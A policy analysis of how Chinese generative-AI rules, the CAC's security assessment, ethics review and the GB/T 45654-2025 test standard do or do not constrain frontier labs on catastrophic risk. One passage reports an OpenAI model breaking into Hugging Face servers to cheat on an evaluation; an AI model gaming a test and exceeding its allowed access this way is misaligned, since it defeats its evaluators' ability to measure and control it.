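# Chinese regulation of generative AI as a constraint on China's frontier labs

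## The claim that Chinese labs face no restraint, and who regulates them

China regulates generative AI, software that produces text, code, images, sound or video, mainly through rules on services open to the public. The lead regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees the country's internet. Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company must usually file it with the CAC and submit a security assessment of its training data, outputs and safeguards. The service must also comply with China's controls on political and other content. The central rule, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Interim Measures), took effect on 15 August 2023.

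The rules matter most for a handful of frontier labs, the companies or institutes that train general-purpose AI models near the current limit of capability. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, became famous abroad with its V3 and R1 models in the winter of 2024–25. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes the Seed models and the Doubao chatbot. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes Kimi. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites independent assessments from mid-2026 that put the leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones.

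### The claim and its two readings

China comes up in the Western argument over slowing AI down because of that short distance. In May 2026 President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours beforehand. The order would have set up voluntary government testing of powerful models ninety days before release, and Trump told reporters he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" over China. Two weeks later he signed a version that shortened the ninety days to thirty. *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026) recounts the episode. In September the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said there could be no moratorium on AI without losing the edge to China, according to a Reuters report cited in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper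 Global Times. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump rejected a slowdown for the same reason that month.

Developers reason in a similar way, including some who want to go slower. Anthropic, the American lab that makes the Claude models, dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. One of its executives said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The executive did not say which competitors, and they could equally be American. Anthropic's chief executive then called for a slower pace in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but he put coordination with authoritarian governments last of three steps, and only "to the extent this is possible". His sequel at the end of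 November still rejected a pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", as quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

According to this argument, a Western lab that takes extra precautions loses time, while its Chinese rivals lose none because nothing holds them back. The Chinese labs then build the most capable models, and whatever danger the precautions were meant to avert arrives anyway, from developers over whom Western governments have less influence. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that nothing holds Chinese labs back, which few people who use the argument ever defend. Trump and Johnson were talking about a lead, which is a matter of speed, and a rival can be both fast and heavily regulated.

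The claim that Chinese labs face no restraint has two readings. The first is that they are unregulated and may train and release what they like. This is hard to reconcile with Chinese law. Sheehan counts more than half a dozen binding national regulations and calls them the most extensive and burdensome in the world over the past four years. The second is that the rules exist but don't matter. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) found foreign analysts dismissing them as meaningless, arguing that Xi Jinping and the Communist Party can disregard their own rules whenever they choose. Perhaps they can, but that doesn't help a company that needs the CAC's approval to launch a product.

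On the other reading, the rules exist and may even hurt the labs, but nothing in them lowers catastrophic risk, the risk of mass harm from AI. The main routes to such harm are help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they can no longer correct or stop it. *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks* (Uren, 2026) says that China already has strict AI regulation, but that it focuses on the Party's information control and censorship. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) adds that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. Anthropic competes with these labs and campaigns for tighter controls on the chips they use, so its account needs checking against other evidence. Still, of the two readings, this one is much more serious, and a long list of Chinese regulations does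 not refute it.

If Chinese labs were truly unregulated, an outsider would have to doubt whether Beijing could restrain them at all, but if they are regulated for the wrong purpose, the means to restrain them already exist. A contributor to *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that a government that can make companies prove their models robust against a list of 31 censorship risks can also make them write safety policies and test whether their models help with biological weapons. The government does seem to have that power, but it is less certain that it has the skill, because checking what a chatbot will tell a user about Tiananmen Square is a different job from measuring how far it would help someone grow a pathogen. Even with both the power and the skill, the government may not want to use them for this purpose.

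Advocates of a slowdown have as much reason as their opponents to study how Beijing treats its own labs now. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slower development to make the risks very small, far longer than the American lead would last, so a deal with China is probably unavoidable. Lifland would pause first and negotiate, resuming development only if Beijing seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible.

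One reply to the race argument does not rely on Chinese regulation. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would shift the race by perhaps 1–2%. If that is roughly correct, the United States could take modest precautions without losing the race, even if China took none. The estimate supports a long pause less well, so the facts about China still matter to anyone proposing one.

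### Three questions for each rule

Knowing that China regulates AI tells us little about how constrained its frontier labs are, because a strict rule may not limit what those labs do.

The Interim Measures begin to apply when a lab offers a model to the public. The law firm White & Case notes that they exempt research and development by organisations that offer no service to the public in China. But danger can arise at every stage, including when a lab trains a model, uses it internally, offers it to the public or releases its weights. Many labs release these trained parameters, which allow anyone to download, run and modify the model. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a model from the American lab OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. This could happen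 without any public use of the model, so a rule that begins at public launch would come too late in such a case. There may also be a gap after release, since Hajdari writes that the government's reviews do not extend to later changes.

The rules fairly clearly delayed or deterred some companies early on. Sheehan reports that some waited several months for permission to launch, and that others looked at the requirements and left generative AI for industrial applications. The effect on frontier development is much harder to tell, because a lab can go on training models while it waits to open a chatbot. China's labs caught up with American ones while the rules applied, which shows that regulation and rapid progress can coexist, but the labs might have moved faster without the rules. Sheehan thinks capital, talent and computing power outweigh policy in any case. American export controls also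 limit the supply of chips, and Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes Chinese labs that have reorganised around the shortage and spend engineering time adapting their models to domestic chips. When a Chinese model is released late, the delay may therefore have nothing to do with the CAC.

*Does it target a catastrophic hazard?* The test is what a rule makes a lab look for, prevent or withhold, whatever officials' reasons for writing it. A duty to keep a chatbot from inciting subversion can be expensive to meet without reducing the risk of an engineered pandemic. But a rule written out of political caution could also reduce a real danger. Uren expects Chinese regulators to rein in very capable open-weight models eventually, because people will use them for hacking and some of that hacking will embarrass the Party.

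A rule has to meet all three tests to count as the kind of restraint that, according to the Western argument, Chinese labs lack. Delays in approving chatbots burden the labs but may not address the relevant hazards, while a voluntary document on loss of control addresses such a hazard without necessarily burdening the labs.

### The regulators

The CAC is both a state agency and the office of a Communist Party commission. It started out regulating online content, and its rules reflect that. In 2023, Sheehan called it the clear leader in AI governance but thought its position might weaken as regulation moved beyond content, which it knows best. When its officials first met companies about their algorithms in 2022, they had only a crude grasp of the technology. By 2026, after the CAC had spent years drawing up tests and reviewing the results, Sheehan judged its enforcement far more streamlined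 and reasonable.

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes the technical standards that the CAC relies on. Companies and researchers help shape these standards, which settle many details that the rules leave open.

Three ministries are also involved. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the telecoms and technology industries and co-signs most of the CAC's rules on AI. The Ministry of Science and Technology handles research policy and the ethical review of research, so its remit comes closer to the work labs do before they have a product. The Ministry of Commerce administers export controls, and draft controls now extend towards model weights.

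One agency leads, but regulatory power is shared. Seven bodies jointly issued the Interim Measures, including the science, industry and police ministries and the broadcasting regulator, but not the commerce ministry.

### One word for safety and security

English-speaking specialists usually separate AI safety, which concerns accidents and unintended behavior, from security, which concerns attackers, spies and threats to the state. Chinese has one everyday word for both, *anquan* (安全). Sheehan notes that the "algorithm security self-assessment", which companies must file with the algorithm registry, the CAC's database of algorithms able to sway public opinion, could equally be translated as "algorithm safety self-assessment".

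Chinese uses the same word, anquan, for "safety" and "security", so English translators have to choose between them. They usually write "security assessment" for the review of generative AI services and "AI Safety Governance Framework" for TC260's non-binding guidance on AI risks. Neither Chinese title specifies which hazards the document covers, but the English versions would naturally lead a reader to suppose that the assessment deals with hackers and state secrets and the framework with runaway AI. In February 2025, Britain signalled a narrower public mandate for its AI Safety Institute by renaming it the AI Security Institute. A Chinese translator could have left the name unchanged.

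Because the term is ambiguous, an official who promises to strengthen AI *anquan* may mean preventing loss of control, data leaks, or political instability, and an English headline about Chinese "AI safety" rules may describe a censorship requirement. Readers can tell which meaning applies only from the hazards listed in the text.

### What each rank of document can compel

Chinese instruments also differ in force, and English summaries often flatten the difference by calling all of them "regulations".

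Laws rank highest, and the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes them. They can carry heavy penalties. White & Case cites fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of annual revenue, and closure of the business, under the Personal Information Protection Law. Prabhakar and colleagues found that China had no standalone AI law as of 15 August 2026, although amendments to the Cybersecurity Law added some AI provisions in January 2026. Administrative regulations, which the State Council (the cabinet) issues, rank next.

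Most of the binding rules on AI sit one step lower, as departmental rules from the CAC and the ministries. Under these rules, officials can order a company to correct faults in a service or suspend it. The rules can create only warnings, public criticism and limited fines on their own, and heavier penalties require a basis in a law. The Interim Measures are departmental rules. White & Case calls them an "administrative regulation", but in Chinese usage that term means an act of the cabinet, which carries more weight. Ministries also issue measures by notice, which rank below departmental rules. Officials apply these too, but they cannot create new penalties.

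Chinese national standards with the prefix GB are mandatory, while those with the prefix GB/T are recommended, and a company may in principle ignore them. GB/T 45654-2025 is a recommended standard, but it sets the tests for the security assessment, so a lab that wants approval has little choice but to meet it. The standard is binding in practice only where that approval is required.

Guidance is not binding, and a lab that ignores it faces no penalty. It can still describe a precaution in more detail than any binding rule, as Prabhakar and colleagues observe of voluntary frameworks generally. Policy plans such as the State Council's AI Plus initiative of August 2025 guide ministries and local governments but impose no duties on labs.

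The main instruments are below. The dates for laws, rules, measures and the national standard are when they took effect; the rest are publication dates.

| Date | Instrument | Issuer | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Provisions on algorithmic recommendations | CAC and three other bodies | Departmental rule |
| January 2023 | Provisions on deep synthesis (AI-generated or altered media) | CAC and two ministries | Departmental rule |
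| August 2023 | Interim Measures | CAC and six other bodies | Departmental rule |
| December 2023 | Measures for science and technology ethics review (trial) | Science ministry and nine other bodies | Measures by notice |
| February 2024 | Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services | TC260 | Technical document |
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework | TC260 | Guidance |
| September 2025 | Measures for labelling AI-generated content | CAC and three other bodies | Measures by notice |
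| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework, first revision | TC260 | Guidance |
| November 2025 | GB/T 45654-2025 | National standard, drafted under TC260 | Recommended standard |
| January 2026 | Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law | Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | Law |
| 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework, second revision | TC260 | Guidance |

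## What the binding rules require

Chinese regulators created a filing system for algorithms before chatbots were in wide use, through provisions on algorithmic recommendation that took effect on 1 March 2022. The provisions deal mainly with how platforms rank and push content in news feeds, video apps and online shops. Their definition of the technology also includes algorithms that generate content, so the CAC could later apply the same filing procedure to language models.

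On paper, algorithm filing is a notice that a company gives after launch. Article 24 of the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), as translated by Stanford University's DigiChina project, requires it for services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". Within ten working days of starting such a service, the provider must report its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and a self-assessment to the registry. The authorities then have thirty working days to issue a filing number, and the only ground for refusal in Article 25 is incomplete paperwork.

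Article 27 requires the same providers to carry out a security assessment "according to relevant State regulations", but does not list what the assessment must examine. The provisions also do not define the trigger for the assessment, which in plain terms is a service's ability to shape what many people think or do. A general chatbot open to everyone surely has that ability. A provider that fails to file and then refuses to correct the fault faces a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, about $15,000. The fine would be negligible for ByteDance, but officials can also suspend updates to the service.

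The deep synthesis provisions took effect on 10 January 2023. They cover AI-generated or altered media. *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), an English version in AGORA, a database of AI laws, includes question-and-answer dialogue in the definition. The CAC had finalized the text on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Providers must verify users' identities, screen what users enter and what the system produces, and label output that could mislead the public. App stores must check that a service has completed its assessment and filing, which helps enforce those requirements.

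These provisions also impose duties on "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey of the rules from the law firm Han Kun, both the supporter and the provider must file if the service can sway public opinion. A frontier lab that sells its model to an app developer may therefore have to file even if it has no app of its own. Article 15 also requires a security assessment for tools that generate faces, voices or other content that might involve national security. Its drafters probably had fake pictures of sensitive events in mind, since the clause lists the nation's image beside national security, though one could stretch it to cover designs for weapons.

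### The Interim Measures

Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA, 2023) applies the rules only to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. Han Kun (2023) summarised the final scope as excluding research and internal applications.

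The opening sentence of Article 2 applies the Measures to services. On the more natural reading, a lab's unreleased models and those it offers only to users abroad therefore fall outside the Measures, even if the lab also runs a public chatbot. A strict reader could argue instead that running a public chatbot, as every leading lab does, disqualifies a lab from the exemption in everything it does.

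Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and keep out content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, advocates terrorism, promotes ethnic hatred, or is violent, obscene or false. They must also prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and other people's rights and health, and make the service more transparent and accurate. Article 4 does not mention biological or chemical weapons, hacking, or control over AI systems. Instructions for making a pathogen would presumably count as a danger to national security or to health, so the provider would have to block them. But the article doesn't require a lab to find out before launch whether its model could guide a novice through making one.

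Under Article 9 the provider is responsible as the producer of the content, so a lab can't simply blame the user for what its chatbot wrote. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If users exploit the service for illegal activities, the provider must also restrict or cut off their access, keep records and report them. The duty to act on misuse is probably the most useful clause in the Measures against hacking, but it can do little about a copy of the model that someone else runs on their own machines.

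Articles 7 and 8 set out the training-data duties. Providers must use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, have consent or another legal basis for using personal information, and take effective measures to improve the data's accuracy and diversity. When people label data by hand, the provider must give them clear rules and spot-check their work. In effect, these duties also affect development, because a lab that plans to launch a chatbot cannot easily replace unlawful training data just before launch. However, they apply only to "providers", which Article 22 defines as those who offer generative AI services, so a lab that uses its model only internally has no such duties under the Measures.

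Article 4 also requires steps to prevent discrimination when designing algorithms, selecting training data and optimising models. The drafters could evidently impose duties on the development stage, but they did so for discrimination rather than for dangerous capabilities.

Article 17 requires services with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity to carry out a security assessment under "relevant state provisions" and complete the algorithm filing introduced in 2022. The Library of Congress (2023), comparing the draft and final texts, describes this as applying to the CAC for an assessment. The article sets no deadline and does not mention approval. The requirement that most constrains Chinese labs comes largely from administrative practice that has developed around this one sentence of law. In practice, a company needs the CAC's approval before launch, through a separate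 and stricter generative AI filing.

Article 19 also gives regulators a power that could matter for catastrophic risk. It requires providers to cooperate with inspections, explain their training data and algorithms, and give technical help. An inspector worried about biological weapons could use it to ask a lab what data its model was trained on, though the article does not direct inspectors to ask this.

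### What the CAC softened

The CAC had published a much stricter draft in April 2023. The table compares that draft, as translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), with the final text from July.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the mainland public; express exemption for research and internal use |
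| Accuracy | Output "shall be true and accurate" | Effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Security assessment | Before any service to the public | For services with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity; no deadline |
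| Faulty output | Retraining or similar steps within three months | Prompt correction, and a report to the authorities |
| Users' identity | Real names | No such clause |
| Misuse | Cut off users who break the law, including by writing malicious software | Act against users engaged in "illegal activities" |
| Fines where no other law sets a penalty | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None; warnings, orders to correct, suspension |

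No lab could have met several of the demands that were dropped from the draft. Zhang (2023), in *China’s New AI Regulations*, called fact-checking all training data "a herculean task" and noted that chatbots of the time could not fully comply with the demand for accuracy. A language model produces plausible text, and its maker can't guarantee that every sentence will be true. Every provider would have broken the draft rules from its first day, and the CAC would have had to choose whom to punish.

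Some of the changes relaxed the rules less than they appear to. The final text dropped the real-name clause, but the deep synthesis provisions still require identity checks. It also dropped the fine, but Article 21 provides for penalties under the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The final text is arguably stricter on faulty output, since it requires providers to act promptly and report what they find.

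The final Measures kept almost all of the draft's political duties. The CAC dropped a ban on content that might disrupt the economic order and added one on harming the nation's image. It also removed the draft's only explicit reference to malicious software. The legal effect may be small, since writing malware to attack someone is still illegal, but the final Measures don't mention any specific cyber hazard.

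It is less certain that the research exemption was a concession. In DigiChina's English translation, the draft covers research and development in their own right, but the Chinese sentence can also mean developing or using generative AI products to serve the public. If so, pure research was never in scope and the July text only clarified this. On either reading, the CAC could have put model training under its rules and instead wrote an express exemption.

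### Labels, companions and ethics review

According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the early rules dealt mainly with content safety, algorithms and data protection, and gave little guidance on ethics, AI agents or human-like services. Regulators have since been filling those gaps, mostly one application at a time.

The labelling measures of September 2025 elaborate the labelling duties in the deep synthesis provisions. Providers must put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's metadata. The labels help people recognise fakes but don't limit what a model can do. The AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has a higher legal rank, but a lab can't violate it because it addresses the state. It commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring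 and safety supervision. Regulators could cite it as a statutory basis for later rules.

The rules on human-like companion services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that simulate a personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, and exclude customer service, work assistants, educational tools and scientific research. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a guide from the law firm Latham & Watkins, concludes that internal use and research are probably also outside their scope. The rules therefore don't cover most of what a frontier lab offers, but they would apply to a virtual companion if it added one.

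A company that does offer one must submit a safety assessment to the provincial CAC before launch and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. It must submit another if new technology significantly changes the service. The company must not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. After every two hours of continuous use, it must remind users who show signs of dependence how long they have been talking. If a user appears suicidal, the company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The draft required a human to take over the conversation. The final text requires only "necessary intervention measures", according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a newsletter from Beijing-based Concordia AI.

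The rules for companion products are real safety regulation. Their most distinctive clauses have little political content, and they show Chinese regulators acting on a hazard other than dissent. But that hazard is emotional dependence, and the burden falls on the companion product. Where no other law sets a penalty, fines reach 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 if the violation endangers life and health and causes harm.

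The ethics review measures matter much more for training models. The industry ministry and nine other bodies issued them in spring 2026. They apply to AI research and development that may pose risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Every company and university doing such work must set up an ethics committee. The draft required this only "where conditions permit", but the final version removed those words, according to Concordia AI's newsletter.

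Under the procedure, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, the project leader submits a plan before the project starts. The plan covers the algorithms, data sources, testing methods and intended uses, and includes a risk assessment and an emergency plan. Under the general procedure, at least five committee members meet, and the committee has thirty days to approve the project, require changes or reject it. It then normally reviews the project at least once a year, and may suspend or end it. The committee must consider, among other questions, whether the system stays robust in extreme situations and whether users can control it and intervene in its operation. The question about user control comes closer to addressing loss of control than anything in the Interim Measures.

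For three kinds of project, outside experts must check the committee's decision before work can go ahead:

- systems joining humans and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications able to influence public opinion or mobilise society;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

A frontier lab's next chatbot model would probably meet the criterion on public opinion. Beijing's concern with opinion could therefore lead outside experts to review a project before training begins, including a decision that had to consider controllability. But Article 26 lets a lab skip the expert review if the project is already subject to filing or approval under the generative AI rules and those rules include ethical requirements. The outside check might then not happen until the service launches, when the lab has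 already trained the model and may have used it internally for months.

### The general AI law

China still has no general AI law. In March 2026 Zhao Leji, the head of the national legislature, promised more research on AI legislation but did not include an AI law in his plans for that year, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026). The legal publisher Chambers says legislative work has moved away from the comprehensive law in earlier plans. In April a senior legislative official was still signalling what MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) calls a "tailored approach".

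By the autumn the official line had changed. At a state planning commission press conference on 3 November, the government said it would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Three days later the legislature closed a session in which it passed laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctica, among others, but none on AI. It did ratify an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports. Nobody has introduced a comprehensive AI bill, so the promised legislation does not yet bind Chinese labs.

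Legal scholars have written several drafts of their own for an AI law. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published one, which DigiChina translated as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0* (2023). Scholars around the China University of Political Science and Law wrote the text in CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2024). Both are about thirty pages long. A draft from Nanjing University in April 2026 is thirteen pages long and leaves the details to later regulations.

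The Nanjing draft, as summarised in Concordia AI's newsletter, would prohibit uses of AI that harm national security or serve terrorism, as well as large-scale unlawful surveillance and discrimination. It would classify other activities as high-risk, including uses that affect life and safety and systems that could trigger systemic risk through automated decisions or spread across borders. Developers would have duties separate from those of providers, which could close part of the pre-launch gap. These are scholars' proposals with no legal force, and not everyone in Beijing wants a general law. Two articles in state media that April argued that conditions were "not ripe" and that a systematic law would be too rigid for a fast-moving technology.

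### Where a lab has no duty

The matrix below covers the AI-specific rules. General laws on crime, personal information and data security apply throughout.

| Rule | Training | Internal deployment | Public service in China | API for business customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm provisions, 2022 | No duty | No duty | Filing and security assessment if it can sway opinion | Unclear |
| Deep synthesis provisions, 2023 | Data security, for providers and technical supporters | No duty | Identity checks, screening, labels; filing if it can sway opinion | Algorithm reviews, and filing if the customer's service can sway opinion |
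| Interim Measures, 2023 | Data duties, for providers of a public service | No duty | Content duties; filing and security assessment if it can sway opinion | Applies if the service reaches the public; otherwise doubtful |
| Labelling measures, 2025 | No duty | No duty | Visible and hidden labels | Depends on whether the earlier rules apply |
| Cybersecurity Law, AI clause, 2026 | No duty | No duty | No duty | No duty |
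| Ethics review measures, 2026 | Review before the project starts, if it may pose the listed risks | Follow-up review, if part of such a project | Follow-up review, if part of such a project | Follow-up review, if part of such a project |
| Companion rules, 2026 | Data duties, for companion providers | No duty | Safety assessment before launch, for companions only | Probably none unless the companion reaches the public |

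The API column is the least certain (an API is an interface through which other software can use the model). Article 22 of the Interim Measures counts a company that provides services through an API as a provider, but Article 2 still requires a service to the public. If a customer builds a public chatbot on the model, the Measures apply to at least one of the two companies and perhaps to both. If a bank uses the model to sort its own documents, there seems to be no service to the public.

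The research exemption in the Interim Measures arguably leaves the most dangerous stage, before release, uncovered. A lab's most capable model is usually unreleased, but staff may already be using it with access to the lab's own systems, and someone could steal it before the CAC knows it exists. None of these rules requires a lab to notify the government when a model exceeds a set level of computing power or capability.

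The objection goes too far as a description of Chinese law in general, though, because the exemption is in the Interim Measures and not in the ethics rules. Research was subject to ethics review even before the AI-specific measures. The Ministry of Science and Technology's general rules on ethics in science, the *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), covered work that might endanger health or public order even if it involved no human subjects or animals. They also put some AI work, including highly autonomous decision-making, on a list for outside expert review, according to Geopolitechs. The 2026 measures give AI projects their own detailed procedure, which includes the question about control. They also require labs to register projects from the expert-review list on a national platform and report on them, so the government should learn of some models before launch.

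How much protection this gives depends on who does the review. An AI lab can usually apply to its own committee, and the lab's staff first judge whether a project is risky enough to need review. Geopolitechs compares the system to the regulation of medicines, which seems generous because a drug company has to persuade an outside regulator. The measures require the committee to consider controllability but do not specify a test, a threshold or a result that should stop the work.

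The system is also very new. In May 2026 the industry ministry started a pilot programme for ethics review, starting in provincial-level regions with national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). A review committee could already stop a dangerous training run under these rules, but a lenient one could approve it. If the lab then kept the model for its own use, no AI-specific rule would require it to submit the model to the CAC's security assessment.

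## The technical standard behind the security assessment

The Interim Measures require a security assessment but do not specify what a lab must check or what score it needs. Those details are in *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), a standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China that took effect on 1 November 2025. About forty organisations drafted it, including labs that must meet it, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, as well as several universities and a research institute of the police ministry.

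The main text sets out duties for companies that offer generative AI to the public. Two appendices, both marked "for Reference", list the risks and describe the test methods. Labs can't ignore the list of risks despite that label, because the main text requires at least 90 percent of a model's sampled output to be free of them.

### The 31 risks

| Group | Number | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion; endangering national security and interests or harming the national image; inciting separatism or undermining unity and stability; promoting terrorism or extremism; promoting ethnic hatred; promoting violence, obscenity or pornography; spreading false and harmful information; other content prohibited by law |
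| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health; other kinds |
| Commercial wrongs | 5 | Infringing intellectual property; breaching business ethics; disclosing trade secrets; monopolistic or unfair competition; other violations |
| Personal rights | 7 | Endangering someone's physical or mental health; misusing a likeness; damaging a reputation; damaging someone's honour; invading privacy; misusing personal information; other infringements |
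| Reliability | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content, and content too poor to help the user, in services such as medical information or critical infrastructure |

The political group makes up about a quarter of the list, and only the group's first three entries are mainly about protecting the state. Many democracies also restrict terrorist propaganda, and few people would object to preventing a chatbot from revealing trade secrets. The list therefore covers more than censorship, although the tests give the political entries extra weight.

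The list of 31 risks does not include weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control by name. As with Article 4 of the Interim Measures, an assessor could stretch the entries on national security, terrorism, physical health or illegal content to cover weapons. But the terrorism entry is about promotion, and a purely technical protocol for growing a pathogen does not promote terrorism. The reliability entries would fault a lethal recipe only if it were inaccurate or useless. No entry comes close to covering loss of control, because every entry describes a problem with a piece of content, and an AI system could escape its operators without producing any objectionable content.

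### How a lab passes

The assessment begins with the training data. A lab must sample each source, such as a website or a purchased dataset, before collecting from it and again afterwards. If more than 5 percent of the material contains any of the first 29 risks (all except the two on reliability), the lab may not use that source. The lab must then filter everything it keeps, and the assessor samples the result by hand and with software.

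To catch bad content, the lab compiles a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updates it weekly, and uses it to screen training data, users' questions and the model's answers. It also writes banks of test questions and updates them monthly. The questions must cover every language the service supports and every kind of content it generates.

The table gives all the minimum sizes and pass marks in GB/T 45654-2025.

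| Check | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Records of source sampling | 10% of records, before and after collection | No source used if over 5% of its content is illegal or unhealthy |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type (text, images, audio, video) | 96% free of listed risks |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | 98% free of listed risks |
| Licences for open-source data | 10% of datasets | All in order |
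| Records for data the lab collected itself | 1,000 items | All in order |
| Owners' bans on collection | 100 items | No banned data |
| Contracts for purchased data | 10% of transactions | All in order |
| Permission to train on users' inputs | 10% of the inputs, or 1,000 items | All in order |
| Data known to contain personal information | 1,000 items or 10%; the same again for sensitive information | Consent or another legal basis for every item |
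| Personal information anywhere in the data | 4,000 items; the same again for sensitive information | Consent or another legal basis wherever it appears |
| Data labelling records | 10 sets | Different people label and review |
| Keyword list | 10,000, with 200 for each political risk and 100 for each discrimination risk | Complete and up to date |
| General question bank | 2,000, with 50 for each political or discrimination risk and 20 for each other risk | Complete and up to date |
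| Answers to general questions, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Answers to general questions, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | Bank of 500, with 20 for each political or discrimination risk; 300 sampled | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must answer | Bank of 500, with 20 on each required topic; 300 sampled | At most 5% refused |

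The keyword list and the refusal test need to cover only the political and discrimination groups. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, a ChinaTalk newsletter guide to the 2024 draft, Bit Wise concludes from this that political censorship is the standard's bottom line. That seems right about the priorities, although discrimination gets nearly the same treatment.

A lab can't pass the assessment by making its chatbot refuse to discuss China, because the questions the chatbot must answer cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, along with gender, age, occupation and health. A model therefore has to discuss Chinese history in terms that officials accept. The standard's main text also requires a service to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously seek illegal content, and to answer all others.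 Taken literally, this would stop a cautious lab from refusing borderline questions about virology, though none of the prescribed tests would detect such refusals.

The 90 percent mark applies to the model's own output, before any filter removes or rewrites it. To pass, a lab has to change the model through training, because filtering the output with a list of banned words would not help.

After launch, the lab must monitor what users type, suspend those who keep entering illegal content, and repeat the assessment in-house after "important" updates, a term the standard does not define. It must also audit its code for vulnerabilities, inspect the model for hidden backdoors, and keep the systems that train the model separate from those that serve users. These security measures protect the model from attackers but do not show whether it could help someone carry out an attack.

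The cost of compliance for a frontier lab is hard to estimate. China Briefing (2026) reports that agencies charge between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan, about $2,000 to $11,000, to help with a generative AI filing, which is trivial for a company that trains frontier models. The data rules probably cost much more. In an April 2024 article quoted by Bit Wise, Alibaba asked for lighter control of training data and more reliance on limits on outputs. Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing data and protecting copyright were difficult to enforce, and an anonymous tech worker in Beijing thought companies could hide non-compliant data from regulators. Labs generally run the tests themselves, but officials also test models before approval and often expect higher scores than the standard requires.

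### What a 90 percent pass rate can miss

If a lab samples 1,000 outputs, a 90 percent pass rate allows up to 100 of them to contain a listed risk. If the model gives a truly dangerous answer once in every 1,000 outputs on average, and each output is independent of the others, the test would miss the hazard altogether about 37 percent of the time (0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37).

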